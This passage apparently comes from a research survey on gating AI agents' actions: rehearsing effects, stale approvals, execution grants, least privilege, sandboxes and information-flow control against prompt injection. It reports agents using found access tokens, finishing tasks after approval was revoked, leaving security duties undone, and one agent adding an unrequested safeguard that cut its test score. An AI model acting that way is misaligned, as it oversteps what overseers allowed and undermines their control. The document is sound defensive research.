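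For comparison, a rule that checked which tables a command would write to stopped all nine commands that openly made an unapproved change. It stopped none of the 27 runs in which a trigger altered the result while the command stayed the same. EffectMatch rejected all 27.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works when it monitors the right places. They are weaker evidence that it would work on ordinary company databases, because the researchers planted the faults themselves in data that EffectMatch was monitoring. Repeating the tests adds little evidence, since the same fault in the same task usually has the same result.

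On 18 tasks, EffectMatch typically took 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but this added only about a millisecond. Checking the routes raised the time for a small database operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. A person would take much longer than the automatic comparison, and EffectMatch locks the monitored tables until it commits or rolls back. If someone took ten minutes to inspect the changes, other programs that needed those tables might have to wait.

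### Writing down the right outcome

Preparation is the larger burden. In one of the 12 tasks, a customer wants to cancel the part of an order that hasn't shipped. The approved outcome has to specify that the phone case is cancelled, the delivered phone stays on the order, the refund is 35 and the money goes back to the original payment methods. EffectMatch would then reject a refund of 36. But the approval "cancel the order" contains none of these details, so a developer has to write the rules that produce them.

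Sometimes a request has no single right answer. In one database task, the detailed instructions implied that nine employees should remain, but a later sentence said ten. The researchers chose nine. They selected the 12 business tasks from those whose requests could be resolved. They implemented three of the 21 database tasks, and most of the others needed extra support or asked for things such as new triggers and access rules.

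An overseer who can't state the outcome in advance can still read a list of observed changes, such as the one try produces. As with a diff, this works best for catching unexpected changes, such as a deleted system folder, and less well for noticing changes that are missing. A compromise is to approve limits, such as "delete only from the test database, and no more than 5,000 records". Limits are easier to write than a full description of the outcome, but clean.sh could stay within them and still delete the wrong records.

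### Copies and forecasts that differ from the live system

HashiCorp warns that the final effect of a Terraform configuration can differ from an earlier preview if other people make changes in the meantime. Terraform also has an option to skip reading the live resources before creating the preview, which saves time but can make the preview incomplete or incorrect.

A copy can also leave out part of the system. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent's likely next steps early in private overlays to save time. An overlay can hold an edited file, but a web service that is already running will keep using the old code until someone restarts it, so a test against that service would test the wrong version. TomasuLLM makes such a test wait for the restart. It also checks that the files a step has read are still current before it applies the result, and in 4,010 audited checks it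 never accepted a result it should have rejected. It blocks network messages inside the overlay, and it doesn't run actions early if they are irreversible or have effects it can't trace.

Rehearsal can also be slow. With `try`, five scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as usual, but a dry run of `patch`, a program that updates files, took 82.6 times as long, presumably because creating the overlay took much longer than the task. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, not against malicious programs that might behave differently during a rehearsal.

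Where a copy is impossible, another AI model can forecast the effects. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, an approver given forecasts was unsure about many safe commands. It also matters who controls the forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes one arrangement in which the agent decides whether to ask for a forecast and can go ahead despite a warning.

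### Payments and messages

Some effects can't be held back for inspection. A negotiating agent has to send an offer to learn how the other side will respond. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has done.

Some services provide a partial preview. Suppose an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 non-refundable flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking succeeds, but together they exceed the budget, and cancelling the hotel doesn't recover the cost of the flight. If both companies quoted prices without requiring a booking, the agent or a gate could add them up first. A hold that expires by itself would also help. But only the providers can add these options.

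EffectMatch has two weaker methods for such services. If it controls the only way to send requests, it can build each request directly from the approval, so the agent can't add anything. Otherwise, it can only restrict the request and inspect the result afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of inspection on GitHub issues, which are written reports of problems or tasks. After changing an issue, they reread five of its fields. They detected all 40 planted changes to the title and stopped dependent work, but the wrong titles remained.

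*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes an action that succeeds even though the agent receives only a timeout. If the action was a payment, the agent can't tell whether it went through, so trying again might pay twice and giving up might leave the bill unpaid. The service can help by letting the agent look up what happened, or by recognising a repeated request and carrying it out only once. In Wang's tests with three families of models, interfaces that handled effects explicitly reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. These interfaces make it safer to continue after an uncertain payment, but they don't show an overseer beforehand whether the payment is a good idea.

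### Tools that misdescribe their own effects

When an overseer can't observe an effect in advance, it often has to rely on the tool's own description. MCP lets a tool server label each tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools in July 2026. Only 12.9% had a label that meaningfully classified the tool as destructive or not, and only 3.1% were labeled destructive. None of the labels specifies how a gate can undo an action, hold it back or find out whether it succeeded.

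Descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to compare tools' descriptions with their code. It found a mismatch in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%), and about a quarter of these had side effects that the description didn't mention. In a sample that people verified, 96% of the checker's alarms were correct, so most of the mismatches are probably real. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as asking for the user's approval, but its code submitted the order immediately. An overseer who believed the description might allow the call, expecting another chance to refuse.

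Such labels matter even more when software uses them to decide what it may run before anyone has confirmed the action. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted tool calls early only if the tool's declaration marks them as safe, so the safeguard works only if the declaration is correct. The paper explains that being safe to repeat is not enough, because deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the file is still gone.

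A gate could treat every tool as dangerous unless it is labelled safe. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, labelling a tool destructive did not affect whether the user was asked to confirm. Some tool authors leave out their own confirmation because they expect the application to ask for it, but most of the applications didn't.

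Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked for approval unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive. Among combinations of 25 applications and a sample of destructive tools, the share that could run without human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Most of the remaining cases involve destructive tools labeled as safe. But users would also receive prompts for 82.6% of the combinations involving harmless tools in the sample, up from 32.5%. If people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, as Anthropic's testers did, some of the added protection would be lost. Correct labels would reduce both the unapproved destructive actions and the unnecessary prompts, but somebody would have to check the labels against the code.

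## Does an approval still hold when the action runs and later steps follow?

A label, a preview or a look at the settings describes the system at the moment someone checks it, but the system can change before the action runs. Suppose an overseer looks up "staging" at 10:00, finds that it points to the test database and allows clean.sh. At 10:02 a colleague points "staging" at the live database, and at 10:03 the script runs. It deletes customers' orders, even though the overseer's check was correct at 10:00.

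### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program with high privileges checks that a user may change a certain file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, someone swaps the file or redirects a symbolic link, which is a name that points to another file. The program then changes a file that the user had no right to touch. Programmers usually fix this by combining the check and the use in a single step, or by locking the file between them. A program can also open the file first and then check the opened file, because redirecting the name after that doesn't change which file is open.

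Agents leave longer gaps, since the model has to interpret the result of one tool call before it makes the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 66 tasks from an existing benchmark covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks had a gap of this kind, in which one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed. They then tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

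- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with gaps reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Merging a risky pair into one tool cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

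With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If those percentages refer to all 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could be chance. The shorter gap is more convincing evidence, because little can change by accident in less than a tenth of a second.

Waiting for approval also leaves time for things to change. If a person takes ten minutes to answer, the gap is more than 300 times as long as the 1.70 seconds between an agent's calls. The system can change during that gap even if no other person touches it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) considers software that adjusts a running system after a reviewer approves each adjustment, and points out that the system keeps changing between the approval and the adjustment. Web pages can also change while an agent is deciding what to click, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026)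 reports that a check just before the click reduces the risk. Research on this is still sparse, and Rashidi found only two papers on it among the 39 surveyed.

Failures have also occurred in products people use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for faults that the developers have since fixed. In five, an approval outlived a change in the facts behind it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product ran something the approval didn't cover. These cases show that a fast gate isn't enough if the approval is vague about what it allows. Advisories include only reported faults, so the numbers don't show which problem is more common.

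### What an approval has to specify

Majid (2026) compared product documentation in *HGC* and found that "approved" means different things in different products. In DeepSeek's agent software, an approval can cover a single tool call. In Codex, it can cover a single command or a whole category of commands for the rest of the session. In Amazon's AgentCore, a favourable decision means that a call satisfied the company's policy, though a person may never have seen it. If a log records all of these as "approved", nobody can tell from it what the approver agreed to.

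The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives an example of a more precise approval. A program's request to publish a make-up quiz lists the course, the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions and two preconditions: nobody has attempted the quiz, and it is still unpublished. A person approves a digest of the whole request. The approval expires after 15 minutes and contains a random number that the program accepts only once. Just before publishing, the program checks the approval and the preconditions again. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

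An approval for clean.sh could work the same way.

| Part of the approval | For clean.sh | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content | A digest of the script | Someone rewrites the script during the wait |
| Target | The test database's address | A colleague points "staging" elsewhere |
| State | The revision number of the nightly job's settings | The job starts reading from the test database |
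| Expiry | 15 minutes | The agent runs the script next week |
| Single use | A one-time number | The agent runs the script again after a timeout |

If the gate passes the address to the script, a later change to "staging" has no effect. This is like opening the file before checking it. The digest covers only clean.sh, not any other scripts it calls. EffectMatch similarly ties its approvals to the state of the task, but it also checks the result.

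### What to compare at the last moment

A gate that rechecks everything just before an action will detect a change almost every time. Most changes are harmless, so the gate must distinguish the ones that matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot passed validation and asks to promote it. An audit update then raises the record's version from 17 to 18. A failed validation would also raise the version to 18, but only the failure would make the promotion unsafe.

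They tested three kinds of recheck on 16 such operations in a real database, with scripted changes just before the agent's write.

| What the recheck looks for | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Attempts that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 29.0% |
| A new version of the record | 80% | 38.1% |
| A failure of the stated safety conditions | 0% | 74.4% |

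None of the three allowed an unsafe write when the stated conditions covered the hazard. Zheng and colleagues then added five hazards outside those conditions, and the check on conditions missed all five. A contract with a missing assumption has the same weakness. A version check blocks more harmless work, but it can catch a hazard that nobody thought of, as long as the hazard changes the record.

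The recheck and the write also have to happen in a single step. A program that rechecked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program with no recheck, because the researchers had timed the change to fall between the two steps. There were no unsafe writes when the gate used its own record of which version the agent had read. When the gate relied on the version number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Most of these involved one small model that often gave the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version.

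A version check can still pass after someone has withdrawn the approval. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes the only approval for it, but the check passes because the files and the destination haven't changed. Conversely, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent whose authorisation for one particular order goes out of date while it keeps its standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000.

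A gate that checks the approval and the version separately may still allow an action it should block. Suppose someone gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. The gate finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), but no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the gate to find a single approval that meets every condition at the moment of commit.

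Agents can't be relied on to check whether an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the approval rule, then changed a fact that the approval depended on. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five models usually finished the task without valid approval, even when they could have looked it up. Prompt notices of the change prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by the other two. In a set of coding tasks, a release service that checked only the files accepted all twelve production releases whose approval the owner had revoked, while a service that also checked the approval accepted none. In eleven of the twelve cases, the agent then published to a staging site, which its instructions allowed and for which it had separate permission.

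### Execution grants and dispatch rights

Two proposals from 2026 turn these ideas into detailed rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a *grant*, a single-use permission for one fully specified action. In the paper's example, a company lets an agent transfer up to 10,000 digital dollars to Alice, and the agent decides to send 7,500. The gate checks that exact transfer against the company's policies and looks for current evidence that Alice is on the approved list, the account has enough money and the required people have agreed. It then issues a grant. The grant becomes invalid if the agent changes the recipient to Bob, if the evidence expires or if either of the two governing policies changes, even if the change seems irrelevant.

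The system has to check the grant, use it up and make the transfer in one indivisible step. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) formally defines such a step as one that takes the system from its state before the decision to its state after the action, with no state in between where something else could happen.

The proposal includes a small working example that gave the expected result in 34 fixed cases and 15 checks on how grants expire, change and end. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. Another 100 trials, in which someone revoked a grant while the agent was using it, also ended correctly. These results show that a program can follow the rules, but they are little evidence about a real payment system, because the example handles one kind of transfer and keeps its grants in a single program's memory.

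In Majid's proposal, an approved action receives a *dispatch right*, which lets the gate send one particular request at most once. Just before sending, the gate checks the approval again and permanently marks the right as used. If the system then crashes or the reply never arrives, the gate treats the outcome as unknown. It doesn't resend the request, and it blocks any other work that might repeat or depend on that request.

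Majid illustrates this with a purchase order. A manager approves the order, but the agent then changes the delivery address, so the manager has to approve it again. The gate sends the order, but the connection fails, leaving it unclear whether the order went through. The company then switches to another provider's agent, which proposes the same purchase under a new number. The gate holds the new order until someone queries the purchasing system and finds the first one. The drawback is that, by default, one unknown outcome blocks everything else in the same run. Majid specifies 13 tests for such a system but reports no implementation or measurements.

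Both proposals assume that every route to the effect goes through the gate. An indivisible step is much easier to arrange when the approval and the data are in the same database. When separate services hold them, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived reservation, which the service holding the data uses up as it makes the change. If a batch of actions can't run as one indivisible step, *AID-Guard* (2026) requires the gate to refuse it or split it into independent parts.

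### Approving a plan that relies on guesses

When an overseer approves a plan, hours can pass before a step runs, and later steps may depend on facts that nobody has seen yet. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planning with missing facts in two text-based worlds. In one world, the agent searches nine rooms for a coin without knowing how the rooms connect. In the other, it moves household objects between rooms. A *committed* agent guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal and replans when an action fails. A *cautious* agent uses only what it has observed and plans as far as an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room.

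The two kinds of agent solved a similar share of tasks. The cautious agents usually had far fewer failed attempts, except in the household world when the model wrote a formal description for a separate planning program. The committed agents needed about 40% fewer model calls in the coin world, but only when they had accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time. Without those statistics, they saved few calls and still had more failed attempts.

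The models treated likely guesses almost as facts. This is a problem for an overseer because an agent may word a guess the same way as an observation in its plan. If a plan depends on four independent guesses, each 83% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 47%. The overseer should ask which steps are based on something the agent has seen.

Huang and colleagues also tried agents that start out committed and become cautious after a set number of failures. One version had fewer failures than a fully committed agent and needed nearly as few model calls. But in these worlds, an impossible move produced only an error message. If "staging" points to the live database, clean.sh runs without an error, so the first sign of a wrong guess may be the loss of customers' orders. Huang and colleagues recommend caution when failures have serious consequences or are irreversible. They did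 not test inaccurate statistics or real systems.

Research on automated planning offers two other ways to handle missing facts. A *conformant* plan reaches its goal in every possible situation without looking anything up. If clean.sh is the only tool for the cleanup, no such plan exists, because running the script does harm in six situations and not running it leaves the test data untidy. A *contingent* plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. For clean.sh, the AI could do the lookups described earlier and run the script only if "staging" points to the test database and either the script deletes only old records or the nightly job uses the separate archive. Otherwise, it would stop and ask.

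An overseer can approve this plan before anyone knows which of the sixteen situations applies. The plan runs the script in six of the ten harmless situations. Stopping in the other four loses nothing, because the credential has no rights on the live database and the command would fail anyway. The approval is sound if the gate does the lookups itself and nothing relevant changes before the script runs.

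Real projects have too many possible observations for anyone to plan a response to each. Instead, the overseer can approve the plan up to a stopping point and decide the rest when more is known. Most people could not stay attentive if prompted after every step, so the best places to stop are just before steps that are hard to undo and depend on a fact nobody has checked.

### Steps that are harmless only on their own

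A gate can check every step at the right moment and still miss harm that comes from the steps in combination. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that, while investigating an outage, reads a log containing an API key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message for the team on call. Reading logs is necessary, summaries are routine and the team expects a message. But if the key, or something derived from it, ends up in the summary, the message discloses a secret. As with the invoices sent to the auditor, looking at any single step is not enough to tell whether harm will result.

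Their system, Cordon, treats the whole task as one unit:

1. It gives each tool result an identifier and records which later results came from it. Here, the record links the log to the summary and the summary to the message.
2. It makes changes to files in a separate copy. The agent can see these changes in later steps, but nobody else can.
3. It puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox instead of sending them.
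4. When the task is ready to commit, it checks the record, the changed files and the outbox together. If they satisfy the rules, it applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

One of the rules forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. Searching the message for the key would miss an encoded or reworded version, but Cordon's record still shows where the text came from. Cordon builds this record from the tool calls as they happen, so it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. The rule is presumably too strict at times, since a summary that leaves out the key still derives from the log. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file has the same drawback.

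Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. With no protection, all 45 ended in a violation. Adapters based on existing defences, such as sandboxes, tool rules and output filters, stopped 14 before the commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a sandbox would not have blocked it. Cordon blocked it because the number of files it would delete exceeded a limit.

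However, Chen and colleagues built the 45 workflows themselves, around the kinds of cross-step risk that Cordon addresses. They also wrote the adapters, which may perform differently from the products they imitate. The results are therefore good evidence that some violations are visible only across steps, but weaker evidence that Cordon would catch nearly all of them in practice. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, which shows that it doesn't obstruct normal work. But those tasks weren't harmless versions of the 45 workflows, so they provide little evidence of how often Cordon would block a legitimate use of a secret.

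When someone approved every flagged action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Cordon can protect only against effects that pass through it and that it can observe. An outbox also doesn't help when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, as in the negotiation described earlier.

### Approved actions that leave a duty behind

Sometimes the harm comes from a step the agent omits. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that restores missing invoices from an encrypted backup. The backup is too large for the computer's memory, so the agent must decrypt it to a temporary file. This is acceptable only if the agent deletes the file afterwards, because later jobs on the same machine could read it. If the agent forgets, it has done nothing forbidden, and the overseer receives no request to refuse.

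They call such a duty an *obligation* and looked for neglected ones in a benchmark of security-sensitive programming tasks. Of the model GLM-5.3's runs that produced working code, 56.92% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. In another model's run, the agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login. The tests passed, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely. An AI model assigned the labels. The rates for everyday work may be much lower, because the benchmark specifically targets security flaws.

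Automated reviewers are poor at noticing what an AI agent has left undone. Feng and colleagues had software engineers check the labels on 240 runs, half of which ended with at least one neglected obligation. The best of 14 existing models found 48.97% of the neglected obligations, and none produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had them. Five of the models, taken together, found 42.82% when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation, but 25.48% when more than sixteen did. They also missed a larger share when a run had several neglected obligations.

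A small model that Feng and colleagues trained for this purpose found 57.52%. When a coding agent received the model's list just before finishing, the share of tasks it completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. That is a large improvement, but about 85% of the tasks still failed on correctness, security or both.

Reviewers lose track of a duty as the work goes on, so it makes sense to write the duty down when the overseer approves the action that creates it. Schneider's monitors can't enforce "Delete the file eventually", because there is never a moment when the agent has definitely broken the rule. The gate can enforce "Don't finish the task while the file exists" by refusing to close the task. The agent could still crash before deleting the file, so a safer approval would have the gate delete it at a fixed time, whether or not the agent is still running.

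## Can limits on what an action can reach replace knowledge of what it will do?

Most of the methods so far help an overseer find out what an action will do, but the overseer can also restrict what it can do. An action's *reach* is the set of things it can technically read or change. If every effect within that reach would be tolerable, the overseer can justifiably approve the action without knowing which effect will occur.

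Suppose the agent's credential works only on the test database. The script could contain anything and "staging" could point anywhere, but no customer would lose an order. This limit reduces the sixteen situations behind "clean.sh staging" to eight, only one of which is harmful. In that one, the script empties the test database, and the nightly job then rebuilds the reference dataset from what is left. The credential gives no access to the reference dataset, but the nightly job has access. An action's reach therefore has to include what other programs automatically do with its results. The company could make the job use the separate archive, or keep older copies of the dataset where neither the agent nor the job can overwrite them. Either change would justify allowing the command.

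Unlike the cautious procedure, restricting the credential also works for scripts that nobody imagined, because no script can reach the live database through a credential that has no rights on it. The limit also covers later commands, so the company can justify checking it more thoroughly than any single command.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of *least privilege* is that a program should have only the authority its task requires. The PocketOS token violated this principle because it could do far more than manage web domains.

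The principle is harder to apply when a program acts for more than one party. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

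The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but it became unsafe when someone gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory. To foresee the problem, whoever approved that permission would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

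An agent can be a confused deputy too, since it holds a company's credentials while reading text written by strangers. The gate could open a connection to the test database and pass clean.sh only that connection, rather than a fixed address, so the script would have no broader credential to use. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that also withdraws each such permission when the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

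### Sandboxes and backups

A sandbox limits the reach of everything that runs inside it, usually by restricting files and network access. In Codex, Auto-review checks only actions that would go beyond the sandbox's limits. A sandbox is easier to reason about if it lists what is allowed and blocks everything else. Lists of forbidden commands are much weaker. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% had gaps, depending on the kind of gap.

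Backups make more effects tolerable. If the company can restore the live database, deleting it causes an interruption instead of a permanent loss. But the company can't count on this if the agent's credential also lets it delete the backups, as happened with Grigorev's automated snapshots, or if nobody has tested restoring them. Restoring a nightly backup also loses any orders placed since it was made. Backups can't undo a disclosure, because the recipient has already read the message.

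Rashidi describes one sandbox that saves and restores an agent's workspace in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. This makes it practical to save before every command, but restoring undoes only the effects inside the sandbox.

### Enforced limits and written rules

Many teams rely on a kind of limit that is easier to set up, a file of written rules that the agent reads before it starts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested such a file on four coding agents with their permission prompts turned off. Three of the agents also faced tasks with tempting forbidden actions, such as calling a destructive function on a mock service. In some runs, a gate in front of the service blocked forbidden requests using a fixed list, without using an AI model.

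Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all of these requests. In 45 runs with no gate and a file of irrelevant text, forbidden requests reached the service in seven runs, and the service refused them in three of those.

These results can't show how much a rules file helps by itself, because a scripting error meant that every run with the file on these tasks also had the gate. The file may have had some effect. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found. In the five runs with it, the token never reached the service, though in one of them the agent tried to use a found token and the gate stopped it.

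The clearest result came from ordinary programming tasks, where two of the file's rules conflicted. One required agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the other required them to add a safeguard against repeated requests. Three agents kept to the task. Codex added the safeguard unasked, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The effect of a written rule therefore depends on how each agent interprets it, while the gate applied the same list to every agent. But the gate, like the written instructions in Anthropic's web test, covered only what its author had thought to forbid.

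Enforced limits also have a drawback. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under limits common in large companies. The strictest setting removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and blocked connections to almost everything except 205 approved internet domains.

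Every agent completed fewer tasks under this setting, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. Excluding those seven, the losses were 2.4 to 13.5 points. Agents rarely gave up early, and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

It was also fairly predictable which tasks the limits would make harder. Before testing any agent, Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest limits. On tasks where those solutions still worked, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could similarly run its routine jobs under a proposed limit to see which ones break.

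The study measured the downsides of the limits but not how much harm they prevent. The limits restricted changing files but not reading them, so an agent could still have read a secret and sent it to an approved domain.

### Labels that follow the data

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that requesting a public web address is usually harmless, but leaks confidential data if the address contains any. A sandbox can prevent the leak only by blocking the site, which also stops harmless requests.

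*Information-flow control* deals with this by attaching labels to data. An integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read them. When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source is, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. If Ana and Ben may read one report, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

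Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic rules:

- An agent may take a consequential action only if its decision to do so rests on trusted data.
- An agent may send information only to people allowed to read it.

Applied simply, the first rule stops most work once an agent reads a stranger's email, because every later decision could depend on that email. Two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

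Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the security policy.

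Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and tell him about a meeting. A planted message might make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy can also refuse any recipient address taken from an untrusted message. That blocks the planted address, but also Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, because both have the same label.

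FIDES, from Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted results in variables, and the planner normally receives only the variables' names. Suppose the next step depends on whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner can have a separate model read the email and answer only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an instruction planted in the email to get through.

### The cost in completed tasks

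Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

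The ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES with label checks allowed none, after Costa and colleagues ruled out three that the benchmark had counted. But the completion rate, averaged equally across the four settings, fell from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and o1, a stronger model, did better. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

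Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance comparable to an unprotected agent's, while Davidovich and colleagues cite a drop of several percentage points. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output on the median task. Performance drops further when an agent works by looking at a screen, because the planner has to anticipate screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such work and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

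Later systems have had mixed results. In *SPA* (2026), label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. They also stopped every attack, but only four of 949 had succeeded without them. That is a large drop in completed tasks to prevent four attacks, though a determined attacker might have found better ones. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent find a permitted way to continue after a block. It completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for one FIDES setup.

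Kim and colleagues extended labels to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. Their tool, Flowsh, tracks which files and websites a command reads and updates the command's label as it runs. Like the tool `try`, it holds back file changes until they pass the check or the user approves them. It checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. The next table shows results with GPT-6.2 Sol and no human approval. The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model did once a planted instruction reached it.

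| Protection | Office-type tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh was as secure as the strict sandbox in this test and far more useful. It completed all 18 office-type runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. When a simulated approver could allow blocked actions, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office-type runs, with about one approval request per completed task. The lax sandbox needed nearly seven requests per completed task to be as secure. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the simulated approver never made a mistake. However, people might pay more attention to one prompt than to seven.

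### What labels leave out

Labels would offer little protection when the agent runs clean.sh. The engineer's request is trusted, the script comes from the company's own project and no information leaves the company, so both rules would allow the command in all sixteen situations. Labels can stop a stranger from directing the agent or receiving its secrets, but the company still needs the restricted credential because labels can't prevent honest mistakes with trusted data.

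The labels can also be wrong. In the Terminal-Bench tests, Flowsh treated package repositories as trusted, so a compromised release like TanStack's would have had the same label as a harmless one. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES doesn't stop indirect leaks. If an agent posts a public notice only when a confidential figure is high, the notice reveals something about the figure even without stating it.

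A guarantee that holds for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that text one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as part of a trusted instruction. Across five models in their benchmark, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and data separately. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce how much useful work label checks block.

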